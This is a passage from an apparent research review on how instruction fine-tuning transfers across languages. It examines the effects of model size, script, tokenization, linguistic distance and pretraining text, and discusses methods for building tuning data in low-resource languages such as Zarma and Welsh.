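| First script experiment | 3.69 | 3.66 | 0.03 |
| Second script experiment | 3.71 | 3.54 | 0.17 |

These gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the change in the gap from one run to another has a standard deviation of about 0.10 and a margin of error of at least ±0.2. The single comparison above is therefore consistent with the added data having closed the whole gap or having more than doubled it.

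Averaging over more runs gives a better estimate. Since scores level off at 400 examples per language, the average of the five runs from 400 to 5,000 can be compared with the average of the three English-only runs. The seen languages then gain 0.17 points and the unseen ones 0.15, so the difference is still 0.02, now with a margin of roughly ±0.1. The gains are smaller than in the worked example because that example used the main experiment's English-only run, which happened to score lowest of the three.

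The instruction-following data from Shimabucoro and colleagues give little support to their suggestion that the persistent gap may reflect limits to cross-lingual transfer. The gap existed before the multilingual examples were added. It would have remained even if transfer had been perfect and Arabic, Korean and Portuguese had gained as much from the examples in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese as those four languages did.

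### What a larger model changes

Model size had a much bigger effect than extra examples. These are the results after tuning on English alone:

| Model | Grade, English | Grade, later seen | Grade, unseen | Maths, later seen | Maths, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.05 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 14% | 11% |
| Aya, 7 billion | 4.19 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 23% | 20% |
| Aya, 35 billion | 4.58 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 61% | 59% |

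Moving from the small Aya model to the large one raised scores in the unseen languages by 0.73 points, compared with 0.26 from adding 400 examples in each of four other languages. The gap between their scores and English scores fell by about half, from 0.70 to 0.36. The gap in instruction following between seen and unseen languages was already zero before any multilingual tuning, so extra data could not narrow it.

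But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and the smaller Aya model have nearly the same number of parameters yet differ by 1.6 points in the unseen languages. Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect that Llama's pretraining included less multilingual text. Kew and colleagues also saw large gains from a larger Llama 2 model, though not enough to make it good at low-resource languages.

In summarisation, the gap was about 0.05 on ROUGE-L at both model sizes. This may be a property of the measure. After English-only tuning, the larger Aya model scored 0.38 in Japanese and 0.33 in English, but it probably does not summarise better in Japanese.

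Larger models were also more accurate overall in Dhaliwal and colleagues' regression on mathematics and API calling. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with about 30 points more accuracy, over three times the benefit of having the test language in the tuning data. However, the regression assumes that size helps every language equally, so it can't show whether larger models narrow the gap.

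### Mixing the tasks

Chat models learn many tasks at once, so Shimabucoro and colleagues repeated the experiment with all three tasks together. They used 5,000 English examples per task and up to 7,000 examples per added language. In most runs, the larger Aya model scored slightly higher in unseen languages than in seen ones, in both instruction following and mathematics. They call this promising evidence of transfer.

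The unseen languages were also ahead before any multilingual examples were added. With English examples alone, they led the four languages added later by about 0.12 points in instruction following, because Chinese, one of the four, scored only 3.19. The other three scored 4.20, against 4.06 for the unseen languages. Adding multilingual examples then shrank the unseen languages' lead to 0.04 points. In mathematics, the outlier was Spanish, which scored 27% with English-only tuning and between 42% and 73% in later runs. By the last run, the seen languages led 68% to 66%.

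The smaller Aya model coped badly with the mixture in mathematics. Its average accuracy swung between 12% and 34%, compared with a best of 41% when it learned mathematics alone. In instruction following, the gap grew with the amount of multilingual data:

| Examples per added language | Runs | Seen languages | Unseen languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.63 | 3.64 | −0.01 |
| 100 to 3,000 | 7 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 0.10 |
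| 3,500 to 7,000 | 8 | 3.82 | 3.63 | 0.18 |

The starting point is a single run and could easily be off by 0.1, but the other two rows average over enough runs that the increase is unlikely to be just noise. This is the study's best evidence that leaving a language out of fine-tuning hurts instruction following. The effect is small, and it appears in the model that also had difficulty learning three tasks together.

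### The same test on models from 2026

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tuned recent base models on classification tasks and other questions with a fixed set of options. Every run in the table below had 24,000 examples. The figures are the difference in accuracy between Tamil and English, in percentage points:

| Tuning data | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
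|---|---|---|
| None | −21.4 | −3.9 |
| English only | −19.6 | −4.6 |
| English and 11 other languages, no Tamil | −16.6 | −4.3 |
| The same with Tamil and Swahili added | −14.4 | −4.0 |

Fine-tuning on examples in other languages reduced Qwen's loss in Tamil by 3 points, and including Tamil reduced it by about 2 more, leaving a loss of over 14 points. When a third of the examples were in Tamil, Qwen still lost 11.9 points. Gemma lost about 4 points whatever the tuning data. The two models are similar in size, so neither size nor tuning data explains why Qwen is so much weaker in Tamil. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining because it was already present in the untuned models. The tuned Qwen figures average three runs, and Du and colleagues treat differences below 1.5 points as noise.

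### Points lost or share kept

Comparisons of finished models of different sizes seem to disagree about whether scale helps. Developers seldom publish the tuning data, so these comparisons can't separate the languages that were in it from those that weren't. They measure the gap between English and other languages instead. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, gave Qwen 3.5 models tasks such as managing email and calendars in 11 languages. The lowest-scoring model, with 35 billion parameters, scored 8.1 points higher in English than its average in the other languages. For the largest and highest-scoring model, with 397 billion, the difference was 12.7 points. They concluded that using a larger model of the same family does not close the gap.

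A weak model has few points to lose, though. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, show the problem with Google's Gemma 3 on a multiple-choice test. The gap grew from 2.7 points with 1 billion parameters to 6.4 with 27 billion, although the larger model kept more of its English ability in other languages. Their alternative is to ask each question ten times in the source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the others. If s is the share of correct answers to question i in the source language and t the average share in the other languages, the transfer score is the slope m that best fits

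$$t_i \approx m \, s_i$$

A slope of 1 means equal performance, and 0.8 means the other languages keep 80% of the success rate. The Gemma models' slope improved from 0.58 to 0.77.

Caciolai and colleagues did not publish the data in that form, but their averages allow a rough comparison. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, while the 397-billion-parameter model solved about 32% and 19%. The gap grew from about 8 to 13 percentage points, although the score in the other languages rose from about 55% to 60% of the English score.

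On the adjusted measure, size helps less than raw accuracy suggests. Bajpai and colleagues tested the factual knowledge of OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both scored about 0.82 on this measure, although accuracy outside the source language was 18.0% for the smaller model and 25.4% for the larger one. Newer models showed a clearer improvement, with a median score of 0.93 on the multiple-choice test, compared with 0.75 for older models. *ATLAS* (2025), a study of pretraining, also reports that transfer between languages that help each other increases modestly with model size.

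How much size helps also depends on the language. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) contains the same translation requests written in seven high-resource languages. The difference between the best and worst instruction language was 27% of the average score for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and about 5% for the model with 27 billion. Low-resource languages have not caught up in the same way. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) reports a gap of 25 to 35 points between high- and low-resource languages that persisted across model sizes. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters scored 86% in Japanese, 70% in Arabic and 41% in Amharic. Most models stayed near chance in Amharic regardless of size.

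## Script, distance between languages and pretraining text

Model size leaves large differences between languages unexplained. Gemma 3, for example, did far better in Japanese than in Amharic, though neither language is related to English or uses its alphabet. The three usual explanations are whether a language shares a script with the tuning languages, how far it is from them in vocabulary and grammar, and how much of the pretraining text was in that language.

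The effects of script, similarity to English and amount of pretraining text are hard to separate because these factors tend to occur together. Spanish uses Latin letters, shares much vocabulary with English and has a great deal of text online, while Amharic has none of these advantages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports strong correlations between several measures of how similar two languages are, including the grammatical features and the tokens they share. If Spanish gains more than Amharic from English examples, we can't tell from that alone which factor is responsible. Exceptions such as Norwegian, which is close to English but missing from some models' pretraining text, help separate the factors.

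### Nine tuning languages and four budgets

Chen, Ji and colleagues started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English requests with answers written by a language model. They used open-source software to translate it into Bulgarian, Chinese, Czech, Finnish, French, German, Russian and Spanish. They then compared four ways of serving all nine languages:

| Approach | Models | Training examples | Relative cost |
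|---|---|---|---|
| One model per language | 9 | 52,000 each | 9 |
| Full multilingual set | 1 | 468,000 | 9 |
| English only | 1 | 52,000 | 1 |
| Small multilingual sample | 1 | 52,000 in all nine languages | 1 |

They tried each approach with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, mainly on versions of BLOOM with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. They ran each training job once.

The test languages were meant to vary in closeness to English. French and Spanish share its script. Bulgarian and Russian are also European but use Cyrillic, and Chinese is distant from English but has plenty of pretraining text. The two languages outside the fine-tuning data are Bengali, which is distant from English and has its own script, and Norwegian, which has less pretraining text but uses Latin letters. Native speakers translated the 50 prompts, and scores run from 0 to 150.

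Models tuned only on English did reasonably well in Spanish and French and very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The one exception was BLOOM, which was not far behind in Chinese after full fine-tuning on English. English-only models also lost far more points than the others when the language of the answer was checked, so many of their low scores probably come from replies in the wrong language.

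Tuning on the small multilingual sample took the same compute as English-only tuning and gave much more dependable results across the six tuning languages in the test. It sometimes matched a model dedicated to a single language. Tuning on the full multilingual set was slightly better still. Chen, Ji and colleagues also used LoRA to compare five base models of about 7 billion parameters in six languages, and the dedicated model came first in only 2 of the 30 cases. Full fine-tuning gave mixed results, with dedicated models generally ahead for the smallest and largest versions of BLOOM.

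In Bengali and Norwegian, however, the small sample beat the full set. Chen, Ji and colleagues conclude that developers should avoid overfitting to the tuning languages if they expect requests in other languages. Training on the full set used nine times as many examples for the same number of passes through the data, so the extra training steps may have caused its lower performance. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers two languages with 50 prompts each.

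How English-only models compared with multilingual ones also depended on the tuning method. They were far behind in both unseen languages with LoRA, but close or even ahead with full fine-tuning.

### Why Norwegian did worse than Bengali

If closeness to English decided how well instruction following transfers, Norwegian should have done better than Bengali. It did much worse. The published charts need a scale up to about 40 points for Norwegian and about 100 for Bengali. Chen, Ji and colleagues suggest that Norwegian may be an outlier, but BLOOM's pretraining data offer a simpler explanation. The sizes below come from Le Scao and colleagues, and the shares of stray text from Muennighoff and colleagues:

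| Test language | In the multilingual tuning data | Script | Text in BLOOM's pretraining corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | yes | Chinese | 262 GB |
| French | yes | Latin | 208 GB |
| Spanish | yes | Latin | 175 GB |
| Bulgarian | yes | Cyrillic | not listed, 0.05% stray text |
| Russian | yes | Cyrillic | not listed, 0.03% stray text |
| Bengali | no | Bengali | 18.6 GB |
| Norwegian | no | Latin | not listed |

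BLOOM's pretraining corpus contained 18.6 gigabytes of Bengali and at most traces of Norwegian. English is the only Germanic language on the corpus list, so BLOOM could not have learned much from Swedish, Danish or German either. Chen, Ji and colleagues chose Norwegian as the unseen language closer to English, but it was also the one with little or no text in BLOOM's pretraining data.

The same confound affects the comparison of scripts. French and Spanish share English's script and are two of the largest languages in the corpus. Bulgarian and Russian use Cyrillic and are officially absent from the corpus, as *BLOOM+1* (2022), a project to add languages to BLOOM, also notes. Either the different script or the lack of pretraining text could therefore explain why these two languages did badly after English-only tuning. Chinese is a useful test because it is distant from English but has more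 text in the corpus than French. Its low scores with LoRA point to distance as the explanation, while its good scores with full fine-tuning point to pretraining text.

Part of the Norwegian result may be a measurement error. An answer in the right language gets at least 1 point, so a total of 40 over 50 prompts means that the language check rejected at least ten answers. Some of these may have been acceptable Norwegian that the software misidentified as Danish. But even if every rejected answer had been passable and earned 1 point, the total would have risen only to between 50 and 76.

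### The same languages with other base models

A better test keeps the language and the tuning data fixed and changes the base model. Chen, Ji and colleagues did this when they tuned several base models with LoRA on the full multilingual set, although they used the results to compare tuning methods. These are GPT-3.5's scores:

| Base model | Pretraining text | Chinese | Bulgarian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
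| BLOOM | much Chinese, almost no Bulgarian or Russian | 119.5 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| LLaMA | mainly English, some European languages in Latin and Cyrillic script | 95 | 119.5 | 129 |
| OpenLLaMA | similar to LLaMA | 80 | 110 | 115 |

Chinese is 29 points ahead of Bulgarian with BLOOM but 24.5 points behind with LLaMA. Human graders saw a larger reversal, from a Chinese lead of 50.5 points to a deficit of 23. Bulgarian's script and distance from English are the same in both rows, so they cannot explain the change. The change is also far too large to be sampling error from a 50-prompt test.

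The base models differ in other ways, such as their tokenizers and the total amount of pretraining text. But a better model overall would improve results in all three languages, and Chinese got worse while the other two improved. Because all three languages were in the tuning data, the table shows that pretraining text affects how well a tuned model answers, but not how much a language left out of that data gains from examples in other languages.

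### Seven Slavic languages

Shaham and colleagues tested the effect of similarity more directly by using languages from a single family. They tuned seven copies of PaLM 2-S, each on the same examples in a different Slavic language, and tested each copy in the other six languages.

| Language | Branch | Script | Mutually intelligible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | East | Cyrillic | none of the others |
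| Serbian | South | Cyrillic | Croatian |
| Croatian | South | Latin | Serbian |
| Slovenian | South | Latin | none of the others |
| Polish | West | Latin | none of the others |
| Slovak | West | Latin | Czech |
| Czech | West | Latin | Slovak |

Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language written in two scripts, so they are a good test of whether a shared script helps transfer. Serbian transferred to Russian worse than Croatian and Czech did, even though only Serbian shares Russian's script. Mutually intelligible languages did not transfer especially well to each other either. Serbian and Croatian showed no particular advantage on each other, and Slovak transferred to Czech worse than any of the other languages did, although Czech and Slovak speakers can understand each other.

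Shaham and colleagues found no clear effect of script or mutual intelligibility. They note that machine translation studies had found the same when models had enough data and capacity. The result is more convincing for script than for distance, because Polish and Russian are both Slavic and the experiment could not show what happens between languages as different as Polish and Thai. The examples in all seven languages were machine-translated, and differences in translation quality could hide a modest effect. PaLM 2's pretraining also covered hundreds of languages, so the finding may not hold for a model pretrained on little text in most of them.

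### The tuning language's text and the test language's text

A language with a lot of pretraining text might be a better source of tuning examples, or its users might get better answers.

For each of 11 tuning languages, excluding English, Shaham and colleagues compared the number of documents in that language in PaLM 2's pretraining data with the average score across languages of a model tuned on it. The correlation was weak, at 0.22, so the amount of text accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. With only 11 languages, the estimate is also very imprecise, and its 95% range runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. English had the most text and was the best tuning language, so including it would probably have raised the correlation.

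Their scores in each language come from comparisons with a copy of the same base model, which has the same gaps in its pretraining. The scores therefore cannot show whether users get better answers in languages with more pretraining text.

Other experiments do show an effect of the amount of pretraining text in the test language. Muennighoff and colleagues found that BLOOMZ was most accurate in languages that were common in its pretraining corpus, such as English, Spanish and French, especially on natural language inference and sentence completion. This comparison has a confound as well, because they matched the tuning data to the pretraining mix, so languages with more pretraining text also had more tuning examples. Kew and colleagues avoided this problem because none of the languages with little text in Llama 2's pretraining data was in their tuning data. Those languages still ranked near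 the bottom with every tuning mixture.

PaLM 2 could learn to follow instructions about as well from examples in Italian as from examples in a language with more pretraining text. But good answers in Icelandic require a base model that has learned Icelandic, whichever language the fine-tuning examples are in.

### Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese

Shimabucoro and colleagues tested whether the script of the tuning languages matters. They tuned the smaller Aya 23 model on 10,000 English examples plus up to 5,000 examples in each of two other languages, either Spanish and French or Japanese and Chinese. They concluded that examples in Latin script alone do little to improve instruction following in languages with other scripts.

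Their largest runs seem to support this. With 5,000 examples per added language, Arabic scored 3.24 after tuning on Spanish and French and 3.62 after tuning on Japanese and Chinese. The Korean scores were 3.66 and 3.75. But with 2,000 examples the difference almost disappeared. Arabic scored 3.56 and 3.60, and Korean scored 3.67 with both mixtures. Scores from identical recipes can differ by more than that.

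Averaging the seven runs with 100 to 5,000 examples per added language reduces the noise:

| Test language | Tuned on English, Spanish and French | Tuned on English, Japanese and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| French | 4.17 | 4.11 |
| Japanese | 3.47 | 3.66 |
| Chinese | 3.36 | 3.50 |
| Portuguese, in neither mixture | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Arabic, in neither mixture | 3.50 | 3.55 |
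| Korean, in neither mixture | 3.67 | 3.65 |

For the three languages in neither mixture, the choice of script made almost no difference, and even the small difference for Arabic disappears without the largest run. Japanese and Chinese improved when they were in the tuning data. Shimabucoro and colleagues averaged them with Arabic and Korean as "non-Latin" languages, so much of the apparent effect of script comes from having Japanese and Chinese in the tuning data.

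Portuguese is the most informative case because it shares a script and a recent ancestor with Spanish and French. Yet fine-tuning on those languages had no measurable advantage for Portuguese over fine-tuning on Japanese and Chinese. Arabic and Korean are a weaker test because, although they use non-Latin scripts as Japanese and Chinese do, neither shares its script with those languages.

A large amount of Spanish and French data may do harm. In the run with 5,000 examples of each, the Japanese score fell to 3.37 and the Chinese score to 3.04, and the Arabic score also fell. This was a single run, so the drops could be due to chance.

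In mathematics, Shimabucoro and colleagues reached a different conclusion, that models may learn better from Latin-script data. Averaged over the same range of data sizes, models trained on Spanish and French scored 50% in Portuguese, 6% in Arabic and 35% in Korean. Those trained on Japanese and Chinese scored 47%, 9% and 33%. The 33% for Korean includes a sudden drop from 36% to 14% in the largest run. Without that run, the average would be 36%, slightly higher than with Spanish and French. These results don't show a consistent advantage for either script.

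### Fair tokenizers and separate tokens

Script could still matter in pretraining, where a model learns most of what it knows about a language. Earlier pretraining experiments had found less transfer between languages with different scripts, but their tokenizers also split some languages into much smaller pieces. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) separated the effects of script and tokenization by pretraining 39 models with a billion parameters each and varying the tokenizer.

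Some models learned one language and others learned English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, but von Rad and colleagues built them from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. A tokenizer that covers 419 languages has few entries left for Arabic, while one that covers two has many. They measured transfer by comparing the prediction error, or loss, of a bilingual and a monolingual model after the same amount of text in the target language:

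$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{mono}} - L_{\text{bi}}}{L_{\text{mono}}}$$

A positive value means the other language helped. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese. The order was the same with all four tokenizers. On average, changing the tokenizer moved transfer by less than half a percentage point.

Fairer tokenizers made the models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation more alike in the early and middle layers. In the English–German models, at least 90% of sentences matched their translations by layer 10 of 16 with the two-language tokenizer, compared with layer 13 with the 419-language one. But this greater similarity did not make one language more useful for learning the other.

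von Rad and colleagues conclude that the script barrier is not merely a product of unfair tokenizers. Their experiment cannot separate script from distance, however. German and French use Latin letters and are related to English, while Arabic and Chinese do neither. Vietnamese, which uses Latin letters but is unrelated to English, and Russian, which is related but uses Cyrillic, would have helped to tell the two apart.

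Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed linguistic distance altogether. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and added them to the pretraining text a controlled number of times in each of two languages. They then estimated how much each mention raised accuracy on questions in language A:

$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

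N is the number of mentions in each language, and the transfer score is 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 5% means that a hundred mentions in language B have about the same effect as five in language A.

In models with 360 million parameters, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. Gaber and colleagues then trained models on two identical copies of English, with words split the same way but a separate set of tokens for each copy. The score was −2.6%, which amounts to no sharing, and −1.5% with 7 billion parameters.

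When Gaber and colleagues forced matching tokens in the two copies to share 20% of their vectors, the score rose to 8.6%. At 50% it reached 82.7%. Separate tokens can therefore stop a model from sharing facts even between otherwise identical languages.

This fits with the tokenizer experiment. A fairer tokenizer splits Arabic into longer pieces, but these are still different tokens from the English ones. Languages with a common script share more tokens, which may be one reason script matters in pretraining. Having different tokens is only part of the barrier between real languages. When Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to map Arabic words onto English tokens, the score rose to at most 12.6%. Differences in grammar and meaning and the limits of word-by-word translation may explain the rest.

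Neither experiment involved instruction tuning, and the models were small. But if facts learned in English help so little in Arabic, a model must learn from Arabic text to answer factual questions in Arabic. That would help to explain why the English-tuned Llama 2 studied by Chirkova and Nikoulina followed instructions about form equally well in Russian and English but got more facts wrong in Russian.

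### Languages that separate the factors

Several experiments include languages whose script and pretraining text predict opposite results. The table pairs them by base model. None of these languages was in the tuning data for the result shown.

| Language | Base model | Latin script | Close relative of English | Pretraining text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | BLOOM | yes | yes | traces at most | very low scores |
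| Bengali | BLOOM | no | no | 18.6 GB | much higher scores |
| Icelandic | Llama 2 | yes | yes | probably very little | mostly nonsense |
| Korean | Llama 2 | no | no | 0.2 to 1.8 billion tokens | in a group that improved clearly |
| Swahili | Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 | yes | no | unpublished, probably little | often worse than when included |
| Japanese | Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 | no | no | unpublished, probably much | as good as when included, in larger models |

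The Llama 2 results come from Kew and colleagues, and the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 results come from Dhaliwal and colleagues. In all three pairs, the models did better in the language with more pretraining text, even though that language does not use Latin script. In two of the pairs, it is also much further from English. The amount of text is documented for both languages only in the BLOOM pair, but pretraining text is the best-supported explanation because the results agree across different models and tests.

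The experiments by Shimabucoro and colleagues support the same conclusion. After tuning on English alone, Llama 3.1 scored about 1.3 points higher in Spanish, French and Portuguese than in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.5 points for the smaller Aya model and 0.4 for the larger one. The languages and tuning examples were the same for all three models, so most of Llama's gap must come from the base model, although on its own it would look like a large effect of script. The remaining 0.4 or 0.5 points could reflect script, distance, pretraining text or a judge that is stricter in some languages.

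The pretraining method matters as well as the amount of text. *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* compares XLM-R base and mDeBERTa, two classifiers of similar size pretrained on the same multilingual corpus with different methods. After tuning on the same 11 languages, mDeBERTa scored 73.5% on choosing the ending of a story and XLM-R base scored 60.7%. Across all tests, mDeBERTa averaged 59.4% in languages from the tuning data and 58.2% in the others. With a good base model, the choice of tuning languages can evidently matter very little, at least in classification.

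None of these studies varied only the amount of pretraining text in a language left out of fine-tuning. Doing so would require pretraining copies of one model on different amounts of Norwegian text, for example, including none, and then fine-tuning them all on the same examples in other languages. Without this experiment, the evidence supports a ranking of the factors but not an estimate of how much pretraining text a model needs to follow instructions in a language.

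## What happens when a missing language is added to the tuning data

Norwegian and Bengali differ in script, grammar and pretraining text, so a gap in accuracy between them could have several causes. Testing one language before and after adding it to the tuning data rules out most of these, because the script, grammar, test questions and base model stay the same. If accuracy in Thai jumps after Thai examples are added but accuracy in English does not, the examples are the most likely reason.

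### One new language at a time

The longest series of this kind is in *Lucky 52* (Ji and Chen, 2024), another version of their paper on tuning BLOOM in up to 52 languages. They started with English, added Chinese, and then added the other 50 in alphabetical order of their language codes. Each language added its own version of the same 67,000 instructions, so the total amount of data grew at every step, but only slightly late in the series. Thai came 46th and enlarged the data by about 2%, so the larger total can hardly explain a jump in Thai performance at that point.

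Accuracy in a language usually rose as soon as that language was added to the tuning data. Ji and Chen call the improvement remarkable for Thai, Burmese and Russian, which are not official pretraining languages of BLOOM. They published the accuracies only as curves, so there is no exact figure for the typical gain, unlike the 8.9 points that Dhaliwal and colleagues estimated for other models and tasks.

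The paper's correlations between accuracy and summed language similarity help show when the gains came. At each step, Ji and Chen summed the test language's similarity to every tuning language added so far. When they measured similarity by language family, unrelated languages should have added almost nothing to the sum, and the test language itself a full point. For a test language with no close relatives in the series, the sum stays nearly flat until that language is added, then jumps. If accuracy follows the sum closely, it must have jumped at about the same step.

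| Language and test | Place in the series | Official pretraining language | Correlation with number of languages | Correlation with family similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese, story endings | 32nd | no | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Swahili, story endings | 43rd | yes | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Swahili, sentence completion | 43rd | yes | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Thai, sentence completion | 46th | no | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Japanese, pronouns | 21st | no | 0.62 | 0.72 |

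In Burmese, Swahili and Thai, accuracy depended much more closely on whether the language itself had been added to the tuning data than on how many languages the data included. The Swahili figures need some caution, because the paper lists the same figures for geographic closeness, which should rise gradually as languages are added.

Japanese is in the table because of an apparent mistake. Ji and Chen count it as missing from both pretraining and tuning, and report that results in Japanese were often better with more than 20 tuning languages than with fewer. But Japanese is the 21st language on their own list, so the gain they attribute to other languages probably comes from adding Japanese.

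Several languages broke the pattern:

- Turkish had already improved on the untuned model before it entered in 48th place. Its relatives Azerbaijani and Kazakh had joined much earlier, which may have helped.
- Estonian and Italian went on improving after they had entered, as more languages followed.
- Russian gained on the pronoun test when it entered but stayed below untuned BLOOM. Instruction tuning lowered the average on that test.
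- Tamil got worse as the series went on, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and the number of languages, although BLOOM's pretraining included Tamil. The correlation with family similarity was −0.84, so there is no sign that Tamil's own examples reversed the decline.

The 25th model, which added Korean, did worse across the tests, even in English and Chinese, although its training had gone normally. Ji and Chen trained each model only once, so a rise or fall in one model's scores means little unless it persists in later models.

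All three tests are multiple-choice, so the models never had to write an answer. A higher score in Thai may mean that BLOOM learned some Thai from the 67,000 examples, that it learned to follow instructions in Thai, or both. A developer who wants to add a language needs to know which of these abilities the model lacks, because instruction data and plain text come from different sources and cost different amounts.

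### Instructions written backwards from native texts

Many languages have a fair amount of good text but almost no examples of requests with answers. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *MURI*, create such examples by starting from the answer. They take a document that someone wrote in Welsh, for example, and translate it into English with an open translation model. An English-centred language model, Mixtral 8x7B, then writes an instruction that the document would answer. They translate this instruction into Welsh and pair it with the original document.

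The answer keeps its native wording, and only a sentence or two is machine-translated into Welsh, which is the harder direction. On chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, the translation model scored 45.5 into English and 28.8 out of English for the nine languages with the fewest resources. The method needs no human writers, so the cost is mostly computing. It produced 1.7 million examples in 194 languages, and existing datasets brought the total to 2.2 million in 200 languages, but 33 low-resource languages have fewer than 1,000 examples each.

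Native speakers of 13 languages rated 100 instruction-document pairs each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the instructions averaged 0.94 for correct language and the documents averaged 0.83. The documents scored lower even though people had written them, partly because web pages carry stray headers and footers. The fit between instruction and document averaged 0.75. Bavarian was the only clearly low-resource language, and 60% of its instructions did not read like instructions, compared with 11% or less in every other language. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and the translation model mixed in standard German.

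Köksal and colleagues tuned mT5 on the data and compared it with mT0, an earlier model also built on mT5. The new model answered 36.0% of exam questions in 31 languages correctly, compared with 31.5% for mT0 and 25% for guessing. An LLM judge preferred the new model's written answers 59% of the time and mT0's 28%. Aya-101, another version of mT5 tuned on about 25 million examples, did slightly better on the exam questions, at 37.3%.

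They also tuned separate models for ten languages, including Welsh, Lao and Kazakh, with at most 15,000 examples each. Some models learned from MURI examples, some from translated examples in the Aya collection, and some from both:

| Tuning data | Classifying Bible verses, accuracy | Answers preferred to human ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | not tested |
| Aya translations | 35.1% | 3.4% |
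| MURI | 36.3% | 0.7% |
| Both | 37.2% | 3.8% |

Random guessing would score 16.7% on the classification test, so the untuned model could barely do the task. Tuning on a few thousand examples nearly doubled its score, but the model still couldn't write good answers. However, beating a human-written answer is hard, and the judge read English translations of the model's output, which may have added errors. Köksal and colleagues blame the poor answers on mT5 itself. The Bulgarian results support this, since even the model tuned on the combined data won only 7% of comparisons, although Bulgarian has far more text online than Lao or Scottish Gaelic.

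### Model-written examples in Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde

Over six million people in West Africa speak Zarma, but language models have been trained on very little of it. *InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to write 50,000 instructions on 20 topics in French, the region's main contact language. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each instruction into Zarma and wrote an answer directly in Zarma. A second Gemini model then checked every draft using 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries. It accepted 42,902 drafts, corrected 2,535 and flagged 4,563 that it could not fix. Five native speakers reviewed the corrected and flagged drafts.

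Keita and colleagues estimate that this costs $2,445 for 50,000 pairs, compared with $20,045 if people reviewed every pair. The estimate assumes 6,000 reviews at $0.40 each, although the Zarma reviewers were volunteers. But the checker sent 7,098 drafts for review, which would bring the cost to about $2,900.

The saving depends on trusting drafts that nobody reviewed. In a trial, the checker suggested the exact correction for only 34% of sentences with deliberate errors. Native speakers read 300 unfiltered drafts in each of the other two languages and found problems, mostly minor, in about 28% of the Bambara drafts and 18% of the Fulfulde ones. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the finished Bambara and Fulfulde sets went through the checker. The checks in all three languages covered grammar and fluency but not facts.

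The tuned models were still far better than the untuned ones. Native speakers rated 500 answers from each version of Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for correctness:

| Tuning data | Zarma | Bambara | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the language | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Machine-translated from the same French instructions | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| InstructLR | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

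Fluency ratings followed the same order. In direct comparisons, native speakers preferred the InstructLR model to the one tuned on translations 78 to 84% of the time. Automatic scores also rose, but they are weaker evidence than the human ratings. They were based on comparing answers with held-out examples from the same Gemini-written dataset, so a model could score higher by writing like Gemini.

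Llama could produce almost nothing in these languages beforehand, so it must have learned some of the language from the 49,000 training pairs, as well as how to answer. It also got better at identifying the names of people, places and organisations in Zarma sentences, with exact matches rising from 9.8% to 41.2%. But most Zarma answers in the training data had fewer than 50 tokens, so the experiment shows little about longer writing. It covered only the three target languages and did not measure whether Llama's English got worse.

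### Translations that keep the task intact

Translating existing English examples is easier than writing new ones, but translation can ruin some of them. If a request asks the model to correct a faulty sentence, translation software may fix the sentence and leave nothing to correct. If a request asks for a rhyme or for exactly ten words, the translated answer may no longer rhyme or have ten words.

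In *EUROALPACA*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) used Gemma 4, an open Google model, to sort 51,760 English examples by how they should be handled. Gemma approved 54% for ordinary translation. In another 25%, some fields had to stay unchanged, for example because they contained program code. For the remaining 21%, Gemma wrote a comparable task in the target language, such as a new sentence with a typical mistake. Finally, it checked and repaired each finished example. The researchers repeated this for 50 European languages and regional varieties.

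They then tuned four small chat models on different versions of the data, with a separate LoRA version for each language. The table gives averages over models and languages:

| Further tuning | Accuracy on an IFEval-style test | Overlap with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0.124 |
| Everything translated directly | 21.7% | 0.203 |
| Sorted and rewritten | 31.2% | 0.207 |
| Sorted, rewritten and checked | 34.9% | 0.223 |

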